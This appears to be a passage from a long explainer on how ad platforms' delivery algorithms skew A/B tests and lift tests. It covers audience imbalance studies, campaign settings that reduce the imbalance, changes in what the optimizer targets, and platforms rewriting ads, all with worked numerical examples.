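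The study used Facebook's tool for running lift tests on several ads at once. The audience was everyone aged 18 to 40 on Facebook or Instagram within 20 miles of Detroit City Hall, excluding Canada. Twelve ads covered every combination of three jobs, two headlines and two styles of text. One headline was about serving the community and the other about advancing a career, while one style of text was more emotional and the other more rational. Two more ads were public service announcements for local nonprofits. Over three weeks, the 14 ads produced 533,161 impressions among 96,150 people, 50.2% of whom were women.

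Among the recruiting ads, the job advertised made the most difference to the share of women reached. Women were 52.2% of the people reached by ads for domestic violence officers, 49.7% for data analysts, and 47.4% for patrol officers. The domestic violence ads mostly pictured women, while the patrol ads had a man in the foreground. A gap that size among the three jobs would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The wording mattered less, with women making up 50.3% of those who saw the emotional text and 49.2% of those who saw the rational text.

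The audiences of the two public service announcements differed more than any of these groups. Women made up 57.0% of viewers for an anti-truancy announcement, which showed children in a classroom, and 50.8% for a youth sports league announcement, which showed children on a field with male coaches. An advertiser using one of these announcements as a control would have had a different control group depending on which one it chose.

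The gap of about five percentage points among the recruiting ads is small compared with the gaps Ali and colleagues found, but the recruiting ads' viewers may have differed more in ways that Facebook did not report.

### Newer tests on Meta's platforms

Zhang repeated this kind of check in 2023 and 2024 with five sets of ads for articles in a business school magazine. Each set included a control ad based on the magazine's own title and image, and alternatives that groups of MBA students had designed to beat it. Zhang ran every set through Facebook's A/B testing tool twice, once with the algorithm set to maximize clicks and once with it set to maximize views or the number of people reached. Some researchers had recommended the second setting as a way to switch off the algorithm's targeting.

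For each of the ten tests, Zhang checked whether the ads had reached the same mix of age and gender groups and the same mix of US states. If exposure had been random, about one check in 20 would have shown a significant difference by luck. All 20 checks showed one, including those for the tests that maximized views or reach. These results rule out luck but do not show that the differences were large, since even a small gap becomes significant when enough people see the ads. Zhang also concludes that the algorithm affected the differences in click rates between the ads, even after adjusting for demographics.

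The problem has also appeared in research on news and public opinion. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, researchers used Meta ads to show videos to people who do not read the news, then used more ads to survey them. A control group received only the survey. The people who received the survey in the two groups differed in age and gender, which the researchers attribute to Meta's delivery system. People who watched at least half of a video also differed from those who were merely shown it. Meta chose who was shown the video, but viewers decided how much of it to watch.

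### Balance in 185,000 tests

Burtch and colleagues compared viewers on 86 features, rather than only age and gender, in two large samples of tests that advertisers ran in the spring of 2025: 3,204 lift tests and 181,890 A/B tests.

Fourteen of the features are easy to interpret and cover gender, six age groups, number of friends, location, language, type of phone and how recently the person logged in. The other 72 are the numbers in Meta's user embedding, a compressed summary of a person's behavior that the company uses to rank ads. A machine-learning model produces the embedding from records such as pages liked and ads clicked. No single number has a plain meaning like "likes gardening", but together they hold most of what Meta knows about a user that is relevant to choosing ads. They are the closest thing to a published measurement of the hidden types in Braun and Schwartz's model.

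For each feature in each test, the researchers ran a t-test and calculated the standardized mean difference. A t-test checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. When chance alone forms the groups, about 5% of t-tests come out significant at the usual threshold. The standardized mean difference is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary on that feature. This puts all 86 features on one scale. If women are 50% of one ad's viewers and 60% of the other's, the standardized difference is about 0.2, a common cutoff for a concerning gap. The gap between the domestic violence and patrol ads in Detroit is only about 0.1. For the most skewed cosmetics and bodybuilding ads, it is around 2.

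| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Groups compared | Test group and control group | Viewers of each ad |
| Significant t-tests | 5% | 25% |
| Standardized differences above 0.2 | 0.16% | 22% |

The lift tests look consistent with random assignment to groups. This is reassuring about Meta's randomization, but we would also expect it from the design of a lift test.

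The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the A/B tests gave their arms different audiences, budgets or goals. If one arm is aimed at students and the other at retirees, the viewers will differ whatever the algorithm does. These differences do not explain all of the imbalance, since some remained in the 46,912 tests whose arms shared a goal, audience, budget and bidding setup. However, Burtch and colleagues could not detect any in the few tests with the strictest settings.

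The other reason is that some of the tests were small. The researchers worked from a 10% sample of impressions and kept any test with at least 30 sampled impressions in each arm. With 30 in each arm, chance alone would push about 44% of standardized differences past 0.2, but with 1,000 it would almost never do so. The paper does not report how many tests were near the minimum, so readers cannot tell how much of the 22% is noise. The lift tests were much larger on average, so comparing their 0.16% with the 22% exaggerates the contrast.

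The t-tests are better evidence that the imbalance is real, because chance alone would make about 5% of them significant regardless of sample size. Their smaller flaw is that the A/B data count impressions instead of people, so someone who saw an ad repeatedly can appear more than once, which makes t-tests show a difference too often. The researchers doubt that counting people would change the results much, and it seems unlikely to reduce the share of significant tests from 25% to 5%.

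The embedding also reveals differences that an advertiser would miss by checking only the familiar categories. In the A/B tests, 24% of standardized differences on the embedding were above 0.2, compared with 14% on the 14 ordinary features. Targeting may explain part of this gap, since viewers of an ad aimed only at Americans cannot differ in whether they are in America. But the result fits the objection to the personality study, that viewers can be similar in age and still differ in ways that matter more.

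Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis because Meta does not give them the embedding. The three authors who are regular Meta employees own stock in the company. The only author without a job there, Brett Gordon, is one of the three researchers who objected to the personality study in 2018. The finding that lift tests are sound is convenient for Meta, but the finding about A/B tests supports its critics' factual claims.

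### From imbalance to wrong winners

None of these studies shows how often an A/B test picks the wrong ad. That also depends on how differently the viewers respond, which Burtch and colleagues did not measure.

Even a small imbalance between two ads' audiences can badly skew the comparison. In the beauty retailer example, regular customers were 1% of one ad's viewers and 2% of the other's. That doubled the purchase rate, but the standardized difference is only about 0.08, well below the cutoff of 0.2. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that this cutoff comes from a different kind of research and may not suit advertising. It may be far too lenient for rare outcomes such as purchases.

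All of these measurements come from Meta's platforms. Google's auctions work similarly, so divergent delivery is likely there too, but its size may be quite different.

Meta could get closer to an answer with data it already has. For each A/B test, it could reweight the viewers of both ads so that the two groups match on the embedding, and count how often the winner changes. The method would miss any selection the embedding does not capture, and the experience of Gordon and colleagues suggests it could miss a lot.

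## What a test result can be used for, and how to balance the arms

An unbalanced test can still be the right one for choosing an ad. Suppose the sustainability ad brings the landscaper more leads than the aesthetics ad. The landscaper can use that result to choose between them for a Facebook campaign with the same settings. The test compares the ads' combined effects, meaning the effect of each ad together with the viewers the algorithm finds for it, and the algorithm will find viewers for the campaign in the same way unless it changes in the meantime. But the landscaper may also want to choose a message to paint on the company truck. No algorithm decides who sees a truck, so that choice depends on the content effect, which is the difference the messages would make if the same mix of people saw each one.

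### Why platforms defend unbalanced tests

Burtch and colleagues call the imbalance "a purposeful feature" of Meta's A/B tests. Advertisers pay Meta for targeting as well as ad space, and a test without targeting would measure a campaign that most of them will never run. In the earlier example of a Simpson's reversal, everyone responds better to Words, but the algorithm shows Numbers to more responsive viewers. An advertiser who runs Numbers with the same delivery on that platform gets a lift of 0.24 per viewer instead of 0.20.

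Even for this purpose, a lift test on each ad is better than an A/B test, because it measures the conversions the ad caused rather than those credited to it. The difference between the two lifts shows which ad adds more sales per viewer on that platform, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ads' content.

The critics accept much of this. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, Braun and Schwartz (2025) tell advertisers to keep using the tools to predict performance on the same platform. They say anyone who presents a result as a more general finding about the ads should add that the algorithm chose a different mix of viewers for each one. They advise against using the tests as evidence about content for decisions outside the platform, such as brand strategy or offline advertising.

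Braun and Schwartz object that people use the tests for those decisions anyway. They describe a Fortune 500 company that tests ad elements online and applies the results to television, where randomized tests are hard to run. A former researcher at a large platform told them that its sales staff often dealt with advertisers who did something similar and didn't know about the problem. These are anecdotes, but the other side also sees a risk of confusion. In May 2026, four of the five researchers behind the Meta study spoke at the Marketing Science Institute's webinar *Meta Ad Testing Demystified*, which was billed as explaining why divergent delivery "can be both informative and misleading".

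### How researchers have read the results

The evidence of misreading is better in academic research, where studies usually aim to measure the content effect. A psychologist testing whether rounded shapes attract people has little interest in how well Google can find people who like such shapes.

*On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Most of the studies were presented as randomized experiments, and most of the findings were described in causal language. The researchers consider both practices mistaken and found that they remained about as common over time.

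The conclusion that the tools prevent causal inference is slightly too broad. The platform randomly decides which campaign each user may see, so if one of two equal arms produces far more clicks in total, the difference between the campaigns caused it. A researcher can't conclude that the words or pictures would have made the same difference if both campaigns had reached the same viewers. Testing a theory of consumer psychology usually requires that second conclusion.

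David Hardisty, one of the reviewers, gives a commercial version of the warning in UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025). An ad may get many more clicks because Facebook found a small group of people who love it. A company that redesigns its products to match the ad could put off most of its other customers. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (Braun, 2024) describes guidelines meant to help researchers and journal editors decide how much to rely on such studies.

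*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 article in which Biswas, Abell and Chacko argued that rounded shapes in digital marketing increase clicks. They presented one of their studies, which used Google Ads, as a field experiment, although they stated that Google did not randomly assign consumers to the ads. They had planned an even split, but the curved ads got 65,495 impressions and the sharp-angled ads got 83,331, a ratio of 44 to 56. The odds of a gap that large arising by chance are about 1 in 10^460. Kohavi and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a reason to distrust any experiment where it occurs.

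In an ad test, however, a mismatch in impressions doesn't mean random assignment failed. Google may have divided the eligible users evenly and then shown one ad more often because it won more auctions. Equal numbers also don't guarantee that the ads reached similar audiences. In the earlier example, Words and Numbers each reached 2,000 people, but the mix of people was very different.

A test with random exposure can still be unreliable if it is too small. The article's most striking result, a 55% increase in clicks from changing square elements on a website to rounded ones, came from a properly randomized test with only 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about seven million users in total. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

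### Placebo ads and ghost ads

A public service announcement makes a poor placebo even for measuring a single ad, because the algorithm picks a separate audience for it, which can cause a large error.

Suppose the landscaper's aesthetics ad has no effect, and the landscaper compares it with an announcement for a youth sports league. The algorithm shows the ad to people who are already planning garden work, 3 in 1,000 of whom would contact the landscaper anyway. It shows the announcement to parents, 1 in 1,000 of whom would. The ad therefore appears to triple the number of leads, even though it has no effect.

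Ghost ads and Meta's lift tests both avoid this error because neither uses a placebo. With ghost ads, the platform records which control users would have seen the landscaper's ad and compares only those users with the people who saw it. Meta compares everyone who was eligible, including people the ad never reached. Both methods are unbiased, but the extra people in Meta's comparison add noise. In the landscaper's lift test, a test group of 100,000 produced 300 leads and a control group of the same size produced 260. Suppose 120 of the leads in each group came from the 60,000 people the ad didn't reach, or wouldn't have reached. With ghost ads, the landscaper could leave those people out and compare 180 leads with 140. The difference is still 40, but its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, falls from about 24 leads to about 18, which is enough to make the result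 statistically significant.

A platform could in principle use the same kind of record to compare two ads. It would log whether each ad would have reached each user, then compare the arms only among people whom both ads would have reached. Since eligibility is random, the mix of these people should be the same in both arms.

Braun and Schwartz don't expect platforms to offer a balanced test soon. Divergent delivery is profitable, and a test that removed it would let advertisers work out what the targeting is worth and compare it with a competitor's. They also report that an insider at a major platform had heard the change would take "two to three years of engineering work". For now, an advertiser who wants balance has to try to get it through the campaign's settings.

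### Settings that reduce the imbalance

Burtch and colleagues recommend making the arms identical except for the ad itself, and choosing settings that leave the algorithm as little to decide as possible:

- **Audience, budget, bids and schedule** should be the same in every arm. Budget matters even when the ads are identical, since Ali and colleagues found that an ad with a small budget reached a larger share of men.
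- **The objective** should be reach, a type of awareness objective, rather than conversions. To get conversions, the algorithm predicts who will respond to each ad. To get reach, it tries to show the ad to as many different people as possible, whatever their past behavior.
- **Each arm** should have one still image. People's reactions to a video can feed back into delivery, even in an awareness campaign.
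- **Each user** should see the ad about once. The software that paces spending may show two ads at different times of day, and without a limit on repeat showings this can expose different groups more heavily to each ad.
- **Placement** should be manual, for example only in the Facebook news feed. Under automatic placement, the system decides separately for each ad how much to show it on Facebook and how much on Instagram.

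To see how balance varies with these settings, the researchers started with their 181,890 A/B tests and removed those that did not meet the conditions. In the full set, 22% of standardized mean differences were above 0.2. The table covers the awareness campaigns.

| Tests included | Number of tests | Standardized differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness objective in both arms | 8,935 | 12.1% |
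| Also the same audience, budget and bids | 612 | 5.07% |
| Also one still image and about one impression per user | 3 | 0% |
| Older tests with the same strict settings | 17 | 2.8% |
| Case study with five arms and manual placement | 1 | 0% |

Matching the audience, budget and bids seems to do little if the objective is not awareness. It lowered the share of large differences from 16.8% to 14.4% among tests that aimed for conversions, but the share rose from 26.3% to 28.8% among tests that aimed for website traffic.

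Some of the gap between 14.4% for conversion tests and 5.07% for awareness tests could be noise, because small tests produce more large differences by chance. The conversion tests averaged about 23,000 impressions and the awareness tests about 126,000. But a smaller share of t-tests was significant for awareness (18%) than for conversions (32%), even though larger tests make small differences easier to detect. The awareness tests therefore do seem to be better balanced, although 18% is still far above the 5% expected by chance.

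It is less certain that the objective is the reason, because advertisers chose their own settings, and those who chose awareness may also have tested more similar ads. Running the same ads under both kinds of objective is a cleaner check, and Zhang did this with the magazine ads. The arms differed significantly every time, even when the goal was views or reach. Choosing reach may reduce divergent delivery but does not reliably remove it.

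### The dispute over reach campaigns

The idea of using the reach objective predates the Meta study. Orazi and Johnston (2020) wrote that researchers could prevent divergent delivery by choosing it, and presented two A/B tests run this way. Dean Eckles, a critic of the personality study, and later Braun and Schwartz pointed out that the age and gender figures from those tests were unbalanced. Braun and Schwartz concluded that claims that certain settings ensure balance "are, at best, conjecture".

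Burtch and colleagues think Orazi and Johnston's approach was sound but their setup had a flaw. The setup left ad placement on automatic, so Meta's system could show one ad more on Instagram and the other more on Facebook, which have different users.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody in this dispute has run the same ads with automatic and manual placement and compared the viewers. The 3 recent and 17 older tests that looked balanced don't settle it either, because the researchers did not check which placement the advertisers used. Either those advertisers mostly chose manual placement, or a test can look balanced without it.

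### How much the clean results prove

Only 3 of the 181,890 tests, about one in 60,000, met the strict conditions. Any advertiser can choose the settings required, but almost none do, most for the good reason that they want sales rather than reach. A December 2025 summary of the paper by Burtch and colleagues nevertheless says that meaningful comparisons of ad content are possible "without disrupting standard marketing practices".

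There were only three tests, but they were large. They included about 360,000 people in total, or 60,000 in each arm if the tests were about equal in size, which is enough to detect a standardized difference of 0.02 on a single feature. About 5% of the t-tests were significant, which is the share expected by chance.

The 17 older tests are weaker evidence than 17 tests would usually be, because Meta keeps only a random 1% of impressions from that far back. In these samples, about 5% of the t-tests were again significant, but 3% of the standardized differences on the user embedding were above 0.2. Both results make sense if some of the samples were very small. With 200 impressions in each arm, about 5% of differences would exceed 0.2 by chance, but a t-test would also miss a true difference of 0.2 about half the time.

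The case study came from research by Bapna and Burtch on fundraising for women's health ventures. They ran five ads for four days, with a limit of one impression per user per week, and got more than 1.8 million impressions. The balance check again used a 1% sample, which leaves about 3,600 impressions per arm. If regular donors are 1% of one ad's viewers and 1.5% of another's, and only regular donors give, the second ad will bring in 50% more donations even if its content has no effect. The standardized difference between the two audiences is only about 0.045, and a single t-test on a sample of this size would miss it about half the time, even if one of Meta's features identified regular donors perfectly.

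Balance doesn't seem to require ads that perform equally well, even though a difference in performance could lead the algorithm to treat them differently. Burtch and colleagues found that click rates differed significantly between arms in one of the 3 recent tests and 8 of the 17 older ones, and those tests were no less balanced than the others.

This is good evidence that careful settings can remove large imbalances on Meta, but much weaker evidence that they remove small ones. Burtch and colleagues say that balance "can never be guaranteed", and advise treating even a carefully configured test as one piece of evidence among several.

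### A warning sign in age and gender

Advertisers can't see the user embedding, so Burtch and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the age and gender figures that advertisers can see. They used the t-statistic, the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which usually counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction. For each of the 612 awareness tests, they took the largest t-statistic among gender and six age groups. When it was above 1.5, more than 5% of the t-tests on the features hidden from advertisers tended to be significant. The researchers therefore advise experimenters to make sure that no age or gender t-statistic is above 1.5.

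The rule would have flagged the Detroit recruiting test, where the gap in the share of women between the domestic violence and patrol ads has a t-statistic of about 12. But it also flags many tests with nothing wrong. If exposure were perfectly random, at least one of the seven t-statistics would still pass 1.5 about 60% of the time, so a value slightly above 1.5 is weak evidence of a problem.

The t-statistic also depends on the size of the test. Suppose women are 50% of one ad's viewers and 51% of the other's. With 1,000 viewers per ad, the t-statistic is about 0.4, and with 100,000 it is about 4.5. A small test can therefore pass despite a serious imbalance, and a trivial imbalance can make a very large test fail, so it makes sense to look at the size of the gap as well.

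The visible features also don't show every difference between the arms. In the same 612 tests, only 1.3% of standardized differences were above 0.2 on the 14 ordinary features, compared with 5.7% on the embedding.

### A study that followed the advice

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* recently tested these recommendations in practice while studying how the comments under a post affect people who see it. The researchers advertised a post about environmental justice to about a million Facebook users, with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The image, text and link were the same in every arm. They chose the reach objective, split the budget evenly and launched all the ads together. They also tried to limit each person to one impression, and the average was about 1.12 impressions per person.

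They also added their own step of spending enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen areas. This addresses the cause of the problem, because if everyone eligible for an ad sees it, the algorithm has nobody to leave out, and the random division of eligible users becomes a random division of viewers. By their most cautious estimate, they reached more than 95% of the potential audience, though that figure depends on Meta's rough estimates of audience size. The average ad reached about 14,600 people, slightly more than the upper estimate of its audience.

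The arms were very similar. Men made up between 52.2% and 52.5% of each, and people aged 65 or older between 7.4% and 7.6%. The researchers found no significant differences, using a test that accounts for similarities among people reached by the same ad. If we instead treat each person as a separate observation, as Burtch and colleagues do, the gap in the share of older people has a t-statistic of roughly 2.8. The study would then fail the 1.5 rule because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to worry about.

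Compared with showing no comments, showing comments raised overall engagement by 13%, and showing opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43%. The first result is more reliable because it came mostly from clicks to expand the post. Hundreds of people in each arm clicked, and all three kinds of comment section had a similar effect on those clicks. The 43% increase is based on only about 50 responses per arm, since about one person in 5,000 reacted, commented or shared. A few extra habitual commenters in one arm could change that result noticeably, and comparing the arms by age and gender would not reveal this imbalance.

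### What balance costs

The reach objective partly explains the low response rate. The same researchers had earlier run a campaign to collect the comments, with the algorithm set to maximize engagement. It reached about 135,000 people and produced roughly 14,000 reactions, comments and shares, or about one for every ten people. That rate was about 500 times the reach campaign's, and the rate of link clicks was about five times as high (1.3% compared with 0.24%). The two campaigns also differed in their topics, audiences and handling of comments, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. Still, responses should drop considerably when the algorithm stops selecting people who tend to respond.

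Fewer responses mean that a test needs more people. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard formula for a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

users per arm ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting)²

For a click rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p). To detect a 10% relative increase in clicks, an advertiser would need about 120,000 users per arm at a click rate of 1.3%, but about 665,000 at a rate of 0.24%.

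Balancing the arms also reduces sales while the test runs. In their simulation, Braun and Schwartz found that divergent delivery produced extra conversions unless the two ads were equally strong and neither type of user had a favorite. In their first Words and Numbers example, Poets prefer Words and Quants prefer Numbers. When each ad reaches 2,000 people, divergent delivery produces about 915 extra conversions in total. If both ads reach the same mix, with a higher share of Quants than the audience has, the total is about 856, a loss of 6%. If both reach a representative mix, it is 720, a loss of 21%. A reach campaign is closer to the last case, because it gives up most of the targeting instead of just making it equal for both ads.

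The reach objective also changes what the test measures. If the aesthetics ad wins a balanced reach test, that result is useful for the truck. It doesn't predict which ad will win a later conversion campaign, because the algorithm will again choose separate viewers for each ad. The landscaper would have to run two tests to learn both.

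## When the optimizer's target changes during or after the test

Even with two tests, the landscaper would learn only how the ads performed under the delivery algorithm as it was at the time. The algorithm maximizes a quantity it predicts from data, such as the probability of a lead. This target can change as new data arrive, when the platform installs a new model, or when someone changes a setting. A test result from before the change may not hold afterward.

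"Objective drift" is a convenient but not settled term for a change in what the optimizer in effect optimizes for, either during a test or between the test and later use. The established term "concept drift" covers changes in the world that make an old model's predictions wrong, such as a drought that makes homeowners keener to save water. Objective drift can happen even when the homeowners don't change.

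### From a goal to a predicted probability

The landscaper wants profitable contracts that would not have come in without the ads. The algorithm optimizes a number that stands in for this goal, and each step between the number and the goal can make them diverge.

The landscaper first has to choose an event that the platform can record, such as a submitted contact form. Some people who submit the form only want free advice, and an ad that offers a free consultation will attract more of them, which increases the number of leads but not the number of contracts.

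The platform then counts the events it detects and credits some of them to the ad, but it misses others. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, could not observe purchases in physical stores or by people who had opted out of tracking through Apple's iPhone prompt. The platform may also credit the ad with a call from a homeowner who scrolled past it but had already decided to call.

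Finally, the algorithm uses the credited conversions to predict who will convert next, and it predicts poorly when it has few examples. Meta advises advertisers not to optimize for conversions on their own websites or apps if they expect fewer than 50 a week, but 63% of the campaigns that Wernerfelt and colleagues first recruited were not on course to reach 50.

If these gaps stay constant, the test and the later campaign at least err in the same way. Drift begins when a gap changes. For example, when many iPhone users opted out of tracking, their purchases disappeared from the data. Even with unchanged instructions, an algorithm could then learn to favor people whose purchases were still recorded.

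### The same ads with two targets

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured how much the choice of event matters. Two of the four worked at Meta at the time. For one week in the fall of 2021, they experimented on live campaigns whose advertisers had asked Meta to find buyers. For 5% of each campaign's audience and budget, the algorithm kept looking for likely buyers. For another 5%, it looked for people likely to click, which is the closest thing to a purchase that Meta can observe on its own platforms. Both groups had the same ads, but each had its own random holdout of 10%, as in a lift test, because the two targets lead the algorithm to different people.

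The main analysis covers 70,909 campaigns. In the median campaign, only seven people eligible for the purchase-optimized ads bought something, and nobody in the holdout did, so the researchers pooled the experiments to estimate how the true effects varied across campaigns. At the median, $1,000 of purchase-optimized advertising brought in 26.2 customers who would not otherwise have bought, at a cost of $38.16 each. The median loss from optimizing for clicks instead was 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting that loss from 26.2 raises the cost per customer to $49.93, an increase of 31%.

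The researchers' sample favors the purchase target, because a campaign needed at least three purchases in its purchase-optimized group to be included but could have none in its click-optimized group. This rule kept campaigns that had been lucky with the purchase target and gave the click target no such advantage. It probably doesn't explain much of the result, since the researchers found a percentage loss of similar size when they included all 187,922 campaigns. To predict clicks, they also used a simpler model than Meta's own. In a separate check, the simpler model cost about 10% more per purchase, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 31%.

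The gap remained six months later. In a one-week snapshot of purchases, the corresponding costs per additional customer were $112.69 and $154.77. Purchase-optimized ads therefore seem to have done more than speed up sales that were about to happen anyway, although later advertising to the same people may have contributed to the lasting gap.

The same ads brought in about a quarter fewer new customers when only the optimizer's target changed. An advertiser who tests with one objective and then runs the campaign with another makes the same kind of change manually.

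### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

About 10% of the campaigns would have gained more new customers by optimizing for clicks instead of purchases. This is surprising because a purchase is closer to what the advertiser wants. Wernerfelt and colleagues suspect that optimizing for purchases sometimes directs ads to people who would have bought anyway, and that optimizing for clicks reaches a broader group.

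Suppose the landscaper's audience includes past clients and newcomers. The ad raises the share of past clients who get in touch this month from 6% to 6.2%, and the share of newcomers who do so from 1% to 2%.

| For every 1,000 viewers | Past clients | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Leads with the ad | 62 | 20 |
| Leads without the ad | 60 | 10 |
| Leads the ad caused | 2 | 10 |

An algorithm that maximizes the probability of a lead will choose past clients and can take credit for 62 leads, of which the ad caused two. The landscaper would do better with an algorithm that maximizes the difference between two probabilities:

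probability of a lead if the person sees the ad − probability of a lead if the person does not

This difference is the ad's lift, and it is much harder to learn because the platform has to compare viewers with similar people in a holdout, and the differences are often small. By Kohavi and colleagues' sample-size formula, detecting the 0.2-point effect reliably would take about 226,000 past clients in each group. A platform can't run an experiment of that size for every type of customer of every landscaper, so it has to rely on a model that generalizes from other campaigns.

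Meta now offers this as a setting. Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* describes a choice between "standard" and "incremental" attribution for sales, leads and engagement campaigns that maximize conversions on a website. The incremental option uses "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad", as quoted in *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*. The option was available worldwide by June 2025, when Meta was also testing a way to optimize for profit, according to PPC Land's *meta tests profit based roas optimization for advertisers*.

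Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an average improvement of about 20% among early testers. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta reported 24% more incremental conversions than with standard attribution. We would expect an improvement from a target closer to the advertiser's goal. But Meta didn't tell investors how it had measured the 24%, and the landscaper can't learn from an average whether the model works for landscapers. The landscaper would need a lift test to find out.

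The 24% also came from a model that Meta had released that quarter. An advertiser who chose the incremental setting in the summer and left it unchanged was optimizing for a different learned objective by the end of the year.

### Two identical ads

The learned objective can also change during a test, because the algorithm keeps learning who converts. If the algorithm learns separately from the early results of each arm of an A/B test, chance alone can make the arms diverge.

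Suppose the landscaper uploads the same ad twice and tests copy A against copy B. Half the audience are low converters, who become leads 2% of the time after seeing the ad, and half are high converters, who do so 6% of the time. At first, each copy is shown to an even mix of the two groups.

The first 200 viewers of each copy are 100 people of each type, so we would expect about six leads from the high converters and two from the low converters. Copy A happens to get nine and one, and copy B gets four and three. Neither result is unusual. But the algorithm now has a strong reason to favor high converters for copy A, and hardly any reason to do so for copy B. Suppose it raises their share to 70% for copy A and leaves it at 50% for copy B. The conversion rates from then on are:

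- Copy A: 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.8%
- Copy B: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4.0%

If 10,000 people see each copy at these rates, copy A gets 480 leads and copy B gets 400. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.044 × 0.956 ÷ 10,000), or 0.29 percentage points, where 0.044 is the overall conversion rate. The difference of 0.8 points is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance in who converted would by itself produce a gap this large in about six tests out of 1,000, so most advertisers would declare copy A the winner.

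This calculation takes each copy's viewers as given, as does the confidence figure that Meta reports. A larger test makes the problem worse. With 100,000 viewers per copy and the same mixes, the difference would still be 0.8 points, but z would be almost 9.

How long the gap lasts depends on the algorithm. Copy B is still reaching plenty of people of both types, so after another 2,000 viewers it should have about 60 leads from high converters and 20 from low converters. An algorithm that keeps learning would use those leads to catch up, leaving only a small difference in the final result, while one that commits early would leave a large difference.

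Repeating the test with identical ads (an A/A test) would show how much this matters. Suppose the share of high converters in each arm varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, much less than the 20-point shift above. This adds about 0.28 points of random variation to the difference between the arms. With 10,000 viewers per arm, chance in who converts also adds about 0.28 points, for a total of √(0.28² + 0.28²), or 0.40 points. The usual significance test accounts for only the second source, so about 17% of the tests would show a significant difference between identical ads, instead of 5%. With 100,000 viewers per arm, 56% would.

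If neither copy won more often than the other, random drift would be a likely explanation. If the copy uploaded first usually won, something systematic would be wrong with the tool. The tests would also give the landscaper a more realistic margin of error. With a standard error of 0.40 points, a lead of 0.8 points is only about two standard errors.

An advertiser would struggle to run enough of these tests, though. If the true rate of false alarms is 17%, 20 tests will produce three or four on average, but a sound tool would also produce three or more about one time in 13. A platform could run thousands. Even then, the false-alarm rate they measured would be a minimum, because audiences can also diverge when the algorithm predicts that two ads will appeal to different people, and it has no basis for predicting that when the ads are identical.

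### When the platform replaces the model

The platform keeps changing its delivery system after a test ends. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta extended Lattice, its program for merging many ad models into a few, to app ads. This raised conversions by nearly 3%, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In the fourth quarter, Meta launched a new model for choosing Instagram ads, which raised conversion rates by 3%. It also moved Facebook Stories and other placements onto its main Facebook model.

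A larger change followed in the spring of 2026. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which uses large language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every ad separately. Meta first used it in retrieval, the stage that narrows a huge number of ads to a set of candidates. Other improvements to Meta's models that quarter raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7%.

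We can't tell from these averages whether the ad that won an earlier test is still the better choice. If a new model raises the conversions from both ads by 15%, the winner stays the same. But a new model may change who sees each ad. In the earlier example of a Simpson's reversal, Numbers won only because the algorithm showed it to more responsive viewers. If a new model targeted each type of viewer in proportion to the ad's lift for that type, Words would win.

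The average lift of the two ads would rise by about 8%, so the platform could truthfully report an improvement. An advertiser who had run the test a month earlier would be using the wrong ad. Repeating the test from time to time would reveal this, but the advertiser would have to pay for each repeat without knowing whether anything relevant had changed.

### When the platform rewrites the ad

Increasingly, the platform also changes the ads themselves. Advantage+ is Meta's set of automated advertising tools. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price. Meta put the annual revenue rate of its end-to-end Advantage+ products at more than $75 billion in mid-2026, nearly a third of its advertising revenue at the time. More than nine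 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads.

Some of these tools produce variations for the advertiser to use. *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a studio that makes versions of one video with different lengths, audio, captions or endings. Meta also plans to add Muse Image, its image-generating model, to the automated tools. In November 2026, the advertising agency Brainlabs wrote that Meta had not yet added it (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*).

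By the end of 2023, Google was testing its own wording for ads without advertisers' approval. Advertisers noticed, and a Google representative called it a "small test", according to AdExchanger's *Google's AIs Decide To Handle A/Bs; Ended, The Streaming Wars Have*.

If the ad changes during a test, the arm's results no longer come from a single ad. Suppose the landscaper's sustainability ad converts 1% of viewers, and the platform generates a new version that converts 2% of the same mix of people. The platform gives the new version 10% of the arm's impressions in the first week, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. The arm's conversion rate rises from 1.1% to 1.5% to 1.9%, and averages 1.5% if each week has the same number of impressions. The aesthetics ad, which the platform doesn't change, converts 1.4%.

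The sustainability arm wins with a conversion rate of 1.5%, although no single version of the ad ever had that rate. Choosing it is right if the landscaper keeps the automated campaign running, since the campaign now converts at a rate above 1.5%. But the original sustainability message does worse than the aesthetics ad, so painting it on the truck would be a mistake.

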